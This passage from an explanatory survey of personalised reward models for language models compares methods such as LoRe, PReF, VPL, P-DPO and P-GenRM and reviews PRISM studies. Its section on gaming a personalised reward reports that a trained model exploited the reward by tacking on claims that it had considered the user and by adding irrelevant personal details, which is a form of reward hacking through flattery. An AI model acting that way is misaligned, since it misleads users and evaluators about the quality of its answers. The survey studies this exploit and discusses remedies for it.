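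The personalised model had a larger advantage over the pooled one when people disagreed more. As the simulated population became more uniform, the pooled model caught up, while the personalised one hardly changed. The researchers also used existing reward models as stand-ins for people, eight on one dataset and ten on another, treating each in turn as the new user. After 50 answers, the personalised model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. But this test included only contested pairs, those on which at least three stand-ins disagreed with the majority.

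A personalised score is useful only if it changes the responses people receive. In the simplest method, a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. With up to 40 responses per prompt, the simulated users preferred the personalised model's pick more often than the pooled model's, and the advantage grew with the number of responses. Other methods steer a language model towards any weighted combination of rewards while it writes, so a developer can use Finn's weights without retraining anything.

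### LoRe

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from recommender systems. The rewards that people get from responses can be put in a table with a row for each person and a column for each response. If a few patterns explain most of the table, each row is roughly a weighted sum of a few shared rows. Such a table is called low-rank, and LoRe is short for low-rank reward modelling.

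There are far too many possible responses to store the shared rows, so LoRe computes them. It freezes an existing reward model and takes the 4,096 numbers that describe each response just before the final score. A single linear layer turns these into $B$ basis rewards, with $B$ chosen between 2 and 50 using validation data. With ten basis rewards and 643 people, LoRe has about 47,000 trainable numbers, compared with over 2 million for each of two earlier personalised methods, VPL and PAL.

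LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. This prevents wild estimates when a person has given only a few answers, but it also means the model can't represent someone who dislikes what a basis reward favours. If some people want long responses and others want short ones, the model needs a separate basis reward for each preference.

The table compares LoRe with a pooled Bradley–Terry model on people who were not in the training data:

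| Data | Answers per new person | Pooled | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse people | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, similar people | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 answers per training annotator | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 answers per training annotator | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

PersonalLLM uses simulated people, each of whom weights the scores of ten existing reward models differently. Each person always compared the responses they scored highest and lowest out of eight, which helps to explain the high figures. The Reddit and PRISM data come from real people, but the Reddit test involved only 20 new annotators, and the advantage shrank from about six points to two when the training annotators gave more answers.

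The PRISM result is the most surprising, because fewer than four answers per person raised accuracy by ten points, whereas Barreto and colleagues' model needed about ten answers to be of any use. The tasks differ, though. LoRe starts from a reward model that already predicts preferences fairly well, and real people probably don't vary in 13 unrelated ways. Some of the gain could also come from the basis rewards fitting the whole population better than a single score does. A control that gave every new person the average weights would separate this effect from the effect of fitting individuals. LoRe's accuracy did rise steadily as new people gave more answers, so fitting individuals accounts for at least part of the gain. All of these tests used stored answers, so no participant judged a response written for them.

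### PReF and the choice of questions

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method PReF, for personalisation via reward factorisation. They found that training the features and weights jointly was unstable, and that the results varied greatly with the random starting values. They therefore begin with a table of people and response pairs that records who preferred which response. Singular value decomposition finds the few patterns that best reproduce the table, and these provide starting values for the features and weights. Maximum likelihood training then refines those values, with a penalty on large weights.

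PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new person. Let $\Delta\phi$ be the difference between two responses' features. The method asks about the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{\Delta\phi^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta\phi},\qquad H=\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta\phi_s\Delta\phi_s^{\top}+\lambda I.$$

The sum runs over the questions the person has already answered, and $p_s$ is the predicted probability that they prefer the first response in question $s$. $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $H$ measures how much the answers have revealed in each direction, so the formula favours pairs that differ in a direction the earlier questions didn't cover.

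Finn's first answer, Q over P, compared accuracy with caution and brevity together, so it gave no information about how caution and brevity compare with each other. With a light penalty, the rule would therefore choose to compare R, which has only a warning, with S, which is only short. Either answer would halve the remaining part of the triangle. Finn was actually asked to compare P with R, and if he had preferred R, two thirds of that part would have been left.

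PReF can calculate the ideal difference in features and steer a language model to write two responses that differ in that way, so it doesn't have to search through existing pairs.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that this method can estimate a person's weights from 10 to 20 questions. In tests where language models played the users, it beat a standard reward model after five answers. In an experiment with real users, people preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This comparison alone doesn't show how much of that preference came from fitting responses to each person, since a reward model can also improve responses in ways that most people like.

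### Uncertain weights

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, criticise LoRe and PReF for fitting each person's weights in isolation and for giving a single estimate without recording how uncertain it is. Finn's estimate of (0.31, 0, 0.69), for example, gives caution zero weight on the weak evidence of two answers. If most earlier annotators gave caution a substantial weight, Finn probably does too.

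Lee and colleagues instead describe each person by a bell-shaped distribution in a shared space. An encoder network turns each of the person's comparisons into such a distribution and combines them, giving more influence to the more precise ones. The person's weights on the basis rewards then depend on how close the combined distribution is to each basis reward's distribution. A new person requires only one pass through the network, with no fitting. Lee and colleagues report better accuracy than LoRe and PReF on the three datasets in the LoRe table.

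During training, the method also shrinks a predicted preference towards an even split when the basis rewards disagree about the pair, counting each by its weight. This part is less convincing because it treats someone who balances several factors as someone whose preferences are uncertain. If the basis rewards were the rice scores multiplied by Ben's sharpness of 10, the method would predict that he picks Q over P 54% of the time instead of 73%, even if his weights were known exactly. Training could partly compensate by changing the features.

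### Weights that cast votes

Some decisions affect many people at once, so the developer can't give each person a different answer. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes using personalised reward models as a jury. LoRe or a similar method first learns basis rewards and each person's weights. A language model then writes several candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. As society's values change, the developer asks new people a few questions, fits their weights on the existing basis rewards and adds them to the jury.

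Unlike LoRe, Freedman allows negative weights, so one juror can oppose what another favours. The jurors submit only rankings, so larger weights don't give anyone more influence. But rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so the two people like Ben would outvote Eva.

Freedman's experiments used six named features from a questionnaire in moral psychology (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) rather than learned ones. The annotators were simulated, from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with weights chosen by hand. The fitted weights ordered pairs of responses the same way as the true weights 86–91% of the time. Juries of 30 then voted on responses to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven cases out of nine. With mixed juries,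 the rules agreed on one question out of three, so the choice of rule may matter most where people disagree most.

Freedman also bounds the error from outdated jurors. If values shift by at most $\delta$ per period and the jury comes from the last $\omega$ periods, outdated jurors add at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$ to the error. A longer window allows a larger but more outdated jury. The bound covers only preferences that the original basis rewards can express. If later generations care about something that the first annotators never disagreed on, the frozen features may not contain it, in which case no choice of weights can add it.

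### Why learned weights have no fixed ranking

It is tempting to read a person's priorities from their learned weights. Barreto and colleagues write that each feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. But the features are not unique. Take any invertible matrix $M$, and let $w$ and $\phi$ be one person's weights and the features of a response. Then

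$$w^{\top}\phi = w^{\top}M^{-1}M\phi = \big(M^{-\top}w\big)^{\top}\big(M\phi\big).$$

Replacing a network's output $\phi$ with $M\phi$ and the weights $w$ with $M^{-\top}w$ leaves every person's reward for every response unchanged. Both versions therefore predict the same choices, so comparison data cannot distinguish them. Shenfeld and colleagues note that this makes training unstable, but it also limits interpretation.

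For the rice question, suppose the network replaces caution with the sum of accuracy and caution and leaves the other two features alone. To keep everyone's rewards the same, each person's weight on accuracy must fall by their weight on caution:

| Annotator | Weights on accuracy, caution, brevity | Weights on accuracy, accuracy + caution, brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 |
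| Ben | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.35, 0.20 |
| Cy | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0, 0.40, 0.20 |

P now has features (1, 1, 0) and is still worth 0.10 + 0.35 = 0.45 to Ben. But accuracy has gone from his largest weight to his smallest, and Cy appears not to care about it at all. If the network added accuracy to caution twice, Ben's weight on accuracy would be −0.25, and he would appear to dislike correct figures.

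LoRe's restriction on the weights reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it. Suppose its three basis rewards are accuracy alone, the average of accuracy and caution, and the average of all three factors. Ana's weights are then (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), Ben's are (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and Cy's are (0, 0.4, 0.6). These weights satisfy the restriction, since they are non-negative and each person's sum to 1, and the predictions are unchanged. PReF's penalty doesn't remove the freedom either, because rotating the features and the weights together doesn't change the length of any weight vector.

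A ranking of Ben's learned weights therefore has no meaning by itself, and it could change if the developer retrained the model from a different random start. Differences in reward keep their meaning. If the developer adds a warning to P and changes nothing else, Ben's score rises by 0.35 under every version of the features. Measuring the change in score from correcting the figure, and separately from shortening the text, recovers his weights on the other named factors, provided that each edit changes only one quality.

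### Named factors compared with learned features

Choosing accuracy, caution and brevity as the features from the start, with fixed scales, removes the ambiguity. Ben can check whether his weights are right, and a developer can compare them with the ranking he stated. Freedman calls learned bases "not inherently interpretable", and could describe what each century's jurors valued only because the experiment used named factors.

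However, somebody has to choose the factors, and people often can't say why they prefer one response. Bose and colleagues object that dimensions chosen in advance may overlook differences between people within the same category. Personal weights can't make up for a missing factor. If Ana and Ben disagreed mainly about tone, the best weights on accuracy, caution and brevity would still predict their choices poorly. Somebody also has to score every response on each factor, and an AI judge that misses errors would make accuracy look less important to people than it is. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the directions in the weights that affect differences in reward. Because of this, if accuracy and caution always appear together in the data, naming them doesn't help to separate their weights.

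Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features, such as safety or factuality, to the learned ones. This could improve predictions, but it makes the weights ambiguous again. If accuracy is a hand-made feature and the network learns another feature equal to accuracy plus caution, Ben's weight on accuracy is again 0.10 instead of 0.45. His weights on the hand-made features would reflect his priorities only if the developer kept the learned features from overlapping with them.

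## User embeddings, groups of annotators and written preference profiles

In a weighted sum, one more unit of a feature is always worth the same to Ben, but real preferences may be less regular. He might want a warning when he asks about leftover rice but find one tiresome when he asks about films, and he might value the first warning in an answer but resent the third. Weights can capture this only if a learned feature happens to correspond to it. Researchers have therefore also tried hidden vectors, learned tokens, groups and written descriptions. For people who have answered only a few questions, they have used an older statistical technique.

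### Hidden vectors inferred from past choices

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, represent a person by a user embedding, a list of numbers with no assigned meaning. Variational preference learning (VPL) infers it from a few of the person's choices:

1. A language model turns each pair of responses into numbers, and an encoder network reads several pairs from one person along with that person's choices.
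2. The encoder outputs a bell-shaped distribution over possible embeddings $z$.
3. A second network receives a draw from this distribution together with a new response, and outputs the score $r(x,y,z)$.

Both networks train together. For a person with past choices $D$, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y,z)-r(x,y',z)\big)\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

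where $y$ is the response the person chose, $y'$ is the one they rejected, and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model with a personal reward. The second keeps the distribution close to a standard one, so that the encoder doesn't memorise individuals.

The second network can combine $z$ with the prompt and response in any way, so it could learn that Ben wants warnings about food but not about films. A wide distribution means that the estimate of his preferences is uncertain, not that he is torn, as Dee is. For training, the developer needs several answers from each annotator and a record of which answers came from the same person. A new person answers a few questions and, as in Lee and colleagues' method, no fitting is needed. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the most informative questions halved the number needed for the same performance.

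Poddar and colleagues found that different embeddings produced rewards on very different scales, which disrupted reinforcement learning. They replaced each reward with the probability that the person prefers that response over a random one from the dataset. This keeps each person's ranking of responses but flattens large differences, because a probability can't exceed 1.

The tests with language models used artificial users. In one dataset, some users judged responses purely by helpfulness and the rest purely by honesty. With GPT-2 as the language model, VPL predicted 74.8% of their choices and a pooled model predicted 49.8%. With four kinds of user, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. The researchers had removed the pairs on which all users agreed, so the pooled model could hardly do better than chance. With only two kinds of user, the encoder just has to identify which kind a user belongs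 to.

VPL has done worse on data from real people. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, compared personalised reward models on Chatbot Arena and PRISM users whose preferences seemed especially personal. VPL correctly predicted about 58% of choices on both datasets, while a pooled Bradley–Terry model predicted 67% and 63%. The pooled model may have had an advantage because it trained on the unfiltered data, but a method that uses information about the user should not do this much worse.

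Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offer an explanation. The second network receives the whole prompt and response, so it can often reach a fairly low loss without $z$. If the encoder's output is noisy early in training, the second network may learn not to use it, and VPL becomes a pooled reward model. Kim and Kim call this posterior collapse, a term from earlier work on similar networks.

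They tested for it by inventing an opposite for each user, who makes every choice the other way round. For a weighted sum, reversing all of Ana's answers flips the sign of her estimated weights and leaves their uncertainty unchanged. On a simple dataset about pets, VPL's encoder behaved this way with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With an 8-billion-parameter one, it gave each user and their opposite the same embedding, so the embedding contained no information about their preferences. On the helpfulness and honesty data, different kinds of user merged into one cluster, although Poddar and colleagues had found separate clusters with GPT-2. A stronger language model may therefore make personalisation worse.

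Kim and Kim's remedy is a penalty that applies unless the embeddings of a user and the opposite user have means pointing in opposite directions and matching variances. They also give the embedding a richer distribution and make its influence on the reward depend on how informative it is. They report less collapse and better predictions.

### Learned tokens before the prompt

Personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO) trains the language model itself instead of a separate reward model. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) give each user a short sequence of vectors, usually ten, which are trained together with the language model. These vectors go in front of the prompt, and the model processes them like words, though they don't correspond to actual words.

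Let $d_u$ be the reward difference from ordinary DPO between the chosen and the rejected response when the model sees user $u$'s tokens, and let $d_0$ be the same difference when it sees a set of generic tokens. The loss for one comparison is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma(d_u)-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d_0).$$

The loss counts every comparison twice, once as the choice of a particular person and once as the choice of an unspecified person. With $\alpha=0$, it reduces to ordinary DPO and the user-specific tokens have no effect. With $\alpha=1$, nothing directly trains the model to use the generic tokens. Li and colleagues mostly used 0.5.

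Suppose Ana and Ben compare P and Q equally often, each with a sharpness of 10. A model that fits them perfectly scores P higher than Q by 2 with Ana's tokens and lower by 1 with Ben's. With the generic tokens, it must match their combined choices, 57% for P, so it scores P higher by about 0.3. An unknown user gets the generic tokens, so their scores are roughly those a pooled model would give. If the user has written a description of themselves, the model can also use it as input.

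The tokens can influence a response in any way that words in a prompt could, including its tone or structure, which a list of factors might leave out. But the developer needs an identifier for each annotator, and P-DPO has no encoder to turn an annotator's answers into tokens. After Finn answers his first questions, he therefore still gets the generic tokens until the developer trains some for him.

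In one experiment, Li and colleagues relabelled Reddit summaries so that seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as correct extrapolation, since someone who always prefers the shorter text should like an empty one best. This is mathematically right, but a real person who picks the shorter of two adequate summaries still wants a summary. The result therefore also shows the risk of applying a preference far outside the range where the person expressed it.

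A second experiment used six artificial users, each with one preference, such as concise answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, P-DPO beat ordinary DPO 91% of the time. It also won 70% of the time against a model that had the user's preference written in its prompt, although P-DPO was not given that text. The tokens may hold more information about the preference than the written sentence did. However, the prompted model was not trained on the users' comparisons, so the training itself may account for some of the difference.

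On PRISM, all models could read what users had said about themselves. Versions of P-DPO won 62–66% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, but this result comes from only 76 samples, and GPT-4o played the user. Each tie also counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models can both score above 50%. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method with 530 returning PRISM participants and found only a marginal gain over fine-tuning on pooled preferences.

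### One reward model for each group

A developer can also divide annotators into clusters and train one reward model per cluster. The models don't need to share features, so one cluster's reward could be a weighted sum while another's puts accuracy strictly first. Each model learns from many people's answers, and it takes only a few answers to assign a new person to a cluster. If one cluster contains people like Ana and the other people like Ben, and Finn picks Q over P, that choice has a probability of 12% under the model for Ana's cluster and 73% under the model for Ben's, so this one answer favours Ben's cluster by about six to one.

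Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a small language model, GPT-Neo-1.3B, with an embedding for each of 21 annotators, split the annotators into two groups by their embeddings, and trained a reward model for each group. A pooled model picked the preferred summary in 52.1% of test pairs, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the two group models.

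These differences are tiny, and the study gives no margins of error. All three models are close to the 50% that guessing would achieve, whereas LoRe's pooled baseline reached at least 60% on Reddit summaries. Reward models that have learned so little about summaries can't show much about whether groups help. The groups may also be due to chance. In a run with embeddings of eight numbers, the most similar pair of annotators that the study lists had a cosine similarity of 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random vectors of that length, about one of the 210 pairs would be as similar. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary.

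Clusters work badly for people who fall between them. Someone halfway between Ana and Ben picks P over Q 62% of the time, but the two cluster models predict 88% and 27%. Cy has no preference between P and R, but Ana's model predicts that he picks P 95% of the time and Ben's predicts 73%.

One version of P-DPO lets a person belong partly to several groups. It learns 10 or 100 shared sets of tokens, and each person's tokens are a weighted mix of them. This is close to the shared features and weight vectors of the previous section, except that the mix goes into the language model as input, so an equal mix of two sets needn't produce behaviour halfway between them. A mix of Ana's and Ben's weights couldn't describe Cy, because any average of the two puts accuracy above caution, so the developer would need a third cluster.

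### Pulling estimates towards the average

If people give caution a weight of 0.35 on average, a sensible estimate for Finn lies between that and the zero that best fitted his first two answers, and closer to the average the less he has said. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\omega\,\hat\theta_{\text{own}}+(1-\omega)\,\hat\theta_{\text{average}},\qquad \omega=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V},$$

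where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across people and $V$ is the variance of the error in the person's own estimate. More answers make $V$ smaller, which moves $\omega$ towards 1.

Suppose people's weights on caution have a standard deviation of 0.1, so $\tau^2$ is 0.01, and $V$ is 0.08 divided by the number of answers. If Finn's own estimate stays at zero, the combined estimate changes like this:

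| Finn's answers | Share from his own estimate | Estimated weight on caution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 8 | 50% | 0.18 |
| 32 | 80% | 0.07 |

If people differed twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.2, two answers would be enough to give his own estimate half the influence. The method needs ratings or choices labelled with annotator identifiers, and enough annotators to estimate how much people vary.

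Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to how people use a rating scale. Ana might rate responses anywhere from 10 to 90, while Ben keeps between 60 and 80. A rating of 70 is then fairly high from Ana and middling from Ben. Raj models person $j$'s rating as

$$s=\alpha_j\,\hat r+\beta_j+\text{error},$$

where $\hat r$ is the score from a pooled reward model. The slope $\alpha_j$ is how far the person's ratings move when the score rises by one, and the offset $\beta_j$ is where they start. Raj fits both by ordinary regression for each person, then pulls each towards the average. The reward model needs no retraining.

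The main test used 1,394 PRISM participants, who had rated responses on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) on ratings that Raj held back:

| Slope and offset | Error in points |
|---|---|
| Same for everyone | 25.52 |
| Fitted separately for each person | 23.73 |
| Fitted separately, then pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The last row is 8.58% better than the first. Most of that gain comes from knowing each person's offset, since shrinking the offsets alone gives a 7.46% improvement. The improvement from the offsets appears even if the reward scores are shuffled at random, so it reflects who gives high numbers, not which responses they like.

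As long as the slope is positive, the correction also can't change which of two responses scores higher. If the pooled model scores P above Q, so does the corrected model, for both Ana and Ben. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without the personal correction, as Raj's proof implies. The method gives the size of a difference on one person's scale, which a ranking lacks, but it can't represent people who weigh the factors differently. As with Eva's large payments, a steep slope could mean strong feelings or only a habit. Raj found that slopes vary far more between people than rating noise would explain, but this doesn't show which it is.

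Compared with treating everyone alike, shrinkage did worse at around three ratings per person and became useful at about five, while separate regressions needed 20 to do as well. In theory, shrinkage shouldn't do worse if $\tau^2$ and $V$ are right, so the estimate of $V$ is probably unreliable with three ratings. Raj recommends using the average until a person has given five ratings.

The correction made predictions worse for 28.1% of the participants. It pulls people hardest towards the majority when their preferences are truly unusual and they have given few ratings, and Raj recommends checking for this where minority views matter. Grouping people by demographics wouldn't solve the problem, because of six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender was reliably related to the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

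The results also depend on the underlying reward model. In another test, on ratings of responses' coherence, the correction more than doubled the error with Llama-3-8B.

### Profiles in words

A written profile can name factors that nobody chose in advance, and the weights on those factors can change from one request to the next. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) presents an early method, which infers one description of a person from their past choices and uses it for every prompt. P-GenRM, from Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, writes a new description for each prompt, because the same person may want short answers while driving and more expressive ones in a casual chat.

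P-GenRM is a language model that reads some of a person's past choices, any preferences they have stated, the new prompt and the candidate responses. It describes the person, lists criteria with weights, scores each response against them and gives a total. For Ben and the rice question, it might write that he wants practical answers he can read quickly, and give 35% of the weight to a warning. He could read this and object, which no one can do with a hidden vector. For a new person, the model needs only a few past choices and no further training.

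To train P-GenRM, the researchers first had OpenAI's o3 write such evaluations and taught the model to imitate a filtered selection of them. They then used reinforcement learning with two rewards. The model received one for scoring the person's chosen response higher, and an AI judge gave the other for criteria that matched the person's stated preferences. A final stage used more of the difficult pairs.

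| Model, with Llama 3.1 8B | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe profiles | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 evaluations and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

In the last row, P-GenRM evaluates each response 16 times and averages the scores, then adds the average score from the profiles of eight similar users. It finds these users by sorting people into 50 groups by their written preferences. Averaging 16 evaluations without the similar users gave 73.9% and 66.7%, so adding them accounts for at least half of the improvement over a single evaluation. Averaging 32 evaluations without them did almost as well as the last row, at 75.6% and 67.7%, but took more computation. Similar users can't replace the person's own profile, since relying on them alone gave 66.9% and 57.7%.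 Adding 16 similar users instead of eight lowered accuracy to 72.6% and 64.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well o3 predicts users' choices when given different information about them, using a sample of PRISM. With no information about the user, it predicted 62.4% of choices correctly. Accuracy rose to 63.6% with the user's own 0–100 ratings of factors such as fluency and safety, and to 64.0% with a description that o3 inferred from the user's past choices. The difference is too small to show that the description is better than the ratings. Combining the description, the ratings and the user's instructions for the AI raised accuracy to 66.2%.

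However, the readable criteria may not be the reasons for the score. Training rewards P-GenRM for picking the right winner and for writing criteria that a judge finds plausible, but neither reward depends on whether the criteria determine the winner. If Ben corrects his profile, a developer should test whether the scores change.

### Gaming a personalised reward

A language model can also learn to exploit the profile to raise its reward. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from users with written profiles, using a Bradley–Terry reward model that took the profile as input. The language model learned to end its answers with a note that it had considered the user's background, which raised the score much more than it improved the answer.

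Other answers included irrelevant personal details. When a user asked for restaurants near a robotics exhibition, the answer mentioned her Tesla and said one restaurant's atmosphere was as precise as the servo motors she worked on. For Ben, the equivalent would be adding a line to Q saying that it is short because he likes short answers, which would make it longer.

The proposed remedy has two parts. A generative reward model first writes a critique and then scores the response for helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness, with weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. The language model then revises its response using the critique, and trains on the original responses together with a share of the revised ones. The table shows how often the results beat GPT-4o's answers, with a statistical correction for length:

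| Training | Win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward | 51.8% | 995 |
| Reward with critique | 59.5% | 409 |
| Reward with critique, plus revised responses | 64.1% | 447 |

GPT-4.1 judged these comparisons, and in a separate check it agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with one another. But the researchers note that the shortcuts can fool an AI judge, so some of the wins may still come from flattery.

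Before any reinforcement learning, the two kinds of reward model were almost equally accurate. At 14 billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model picked the better response in 78.7% of test pairs, and the model with critiques did so in 80.6%. The pairs came from models that had not yet learned to exploit the reward, so they contained few of the exploits that later caused problems. The accuracies reported for VPL, P-GenRM and LoRe also come from stored responses, so they can't show how well those reward models would stay accurate during training.

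*One Adapts to Any* (2026) argues that personalised rewards are especially easy to game because they are learned from little feedback, covering a narrow range of situations. It adds that a reward model trained only on one person's past judgements may exaggerate that person's extremes, much as P-DPO produced empty summaries for people who preferred short ones. It suggests keeping personal rewards within set limits during training, or combining them with a shared safety model that filters the output, though its own method does not yet enforce such limits.

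## Tests of stated priorities and personalisation with real people

Several of the results above come from PRISM, a dataset in which the same people said what they wanted from an AI system and then rated actual responses. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The samples in Britain and the United States, of 300 people each, matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 smaller national studies. The whole sample still leans towards white, Western and English-speaking people.

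In an opening survey, participants wrote a few sentences about how an AI system should behave and rated from 0 to 100, using sliders, how important it was that its answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then had up to seven conversations, about anything they liked, about their values or about something controversial. Up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model. Afterwards, participants rated how well that model's first answer had done on seven attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in their choice.

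### Do stated priorities predict ratings?

The October 2026 study by Chen and colleagues used these data to check whether people reward what they say they value. The raw slider ratings cluster near the top of the scale, averaging 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, though only 54 for reflecting the participant's own values. The researchers therefore subtracted each person's average from their seven ratings and divided by the standard deviation of those ratings, which leaves only relative priorities.

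This was impossible for 33 people, who had given all seven attributes the same number, because no strict ranking can express that answer. They may really have cared about everything equally, or they may have hurriedly dragged every slider to the end. Their answers would look the same either way. The researchers left them out of this part of the analysis.

For everyone else, they modelled the rating of a response as

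$$\text{rating}=\alpha_c+\sum_k(\beta_k+\gamma_k S_k)\,x_k+\mu+\pi+\text{error}.$$

Here $x_k$ is the amount of attribute $k$ in the response relative to the other answers to the same message, and $S_k$ is the participant's relative priority for that attribute. The term $\alpha_c$ accounts for anything shared by the answers in one conversation, such as a generous rater. The terms $\mu$ and $\pi$ account for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. If people reward what they say they value, $\gamma_k$ should be positive.

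The result depends on how one measures $x_k$, and the researchers tried three ways:

- **Text features.** For each attribute, they picked something a program can count. For factuality, it was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, and for safety, the number of phrases such as "be careful".
- **Fitted mixtures.** They combined twelve text features, weighted to predict how participants had perceived responses.
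- **Other people's perceptions.** They gave each language model a profile, based on how other participants had perceived its answers.

| How the attribute was measured | Average $\gamma$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text features | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Fitted mixtures | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other people's perceptions | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The rice question shows how the text features can fail. P and Q each contain one figure, but P is wordier, so Q has more figures per 100 words and would count as the more factual answer, although its figure is wrong. Someone who ranks factuality first and therefore prefers P would seem to ignore their own priorities. In the data, figures per 100 words had almost no association with how factual participants thought a response was (0.01 on a standardised scale), and cautious phrases had almost none with how safe they thought it was (−0.01).

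Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for a link that is weak or depends on the measure. People may not know what drives their ratings. The features may not capture what people mean by words like "factual". The profiles may do better only because they average many judgements or reflect general quality. Finally, people's weights may change with the request, so that no single list of priorities fits.

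General quality can't explain the whole result. Models that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the others (average correlation 0.92), but priorities still mattered after the researchers removed this common element (0.29). Pairing each priority with the profile for a different attribute gave an average of −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairs in the same kind of analysis.

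The effect of averaging is harder to rule out. Profiles from two halves of the raters agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.83, while the fitted mixtures barely predicted new perceptions (0.01 to 0.12). A noisy measure makes the link look weak even if people follow their priorities closely, so the study can't separate the benefit of measuring the right thing from that of measuring it more reliably. The profiles also describe models rather than responses. People who prioritised safety gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found safe, but this doesn't show that they recognised the safer of two particular answers.

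### Length, which the survey left out

Length had the strongest association with ratings, although none of the sliders was about length. Among answers to the same message, one standard deviation of extra length went with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers went with 2.1 fewer points, and cautious phrases made almost no difference. The models had instructions to stay under 50 words and the median answer had 57, so these participants were mostly choosing among short answers. They may not have liked the rambling of P.

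Participants also judged longer answers to be more factual. Some may have rated longer answers higher because they mistook length for information, but nobody varied length independently of content, so we can't tell from the data whether length itself raised the ratings.

Participants' written feedback predicted how much weight they gave length better than the sliders did. In that feedback, 7% asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer ones. These percentages are too low, because the program that searched the feedback found only about a fifth of the requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers counted only earlier conversations. Relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't predict this weight. A developer who wants to know whether a user likes short answers should therefore ask about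 length.

### How much personal information improves predictions

To measure the practical value of knowing the person, Chen and colleagues predicted which of two responses a participant had rated higher in a conversation they had held back. A pooled model with no personal information got 65.8% of pairs right. They then added one kind of information at a time:

| Addition to the pooled model | Change in percentage points |
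|---|---|
| Written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's taste for particular language models | +0.13 |
| The person's description of what they want from AI | +0.06 |
| Priorities, combined with the models' profiles | +0.02 |
| Feature weights fitted to the person's other ratings | −0.02 |
| Priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |

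The best of these additions corrected about 13 predictions in 10,000. Only the written feedback had a confidence interval entirely above zero, and that interval is not adjusted for the number of comparisons. A more flexible pooled model, again without any personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points. Personal feature weights helped to predict how high someone would rate a response, but not which response they would prefer. This resembles Raj's finding about personal rating scales.

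LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM was over a pooled baseline of 61.0%, almost five points lower than this one. The two studies used different test pairs, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a better pooled model might also have achieved part of LoRe's gain.

### Participants meet models trained on their ratings

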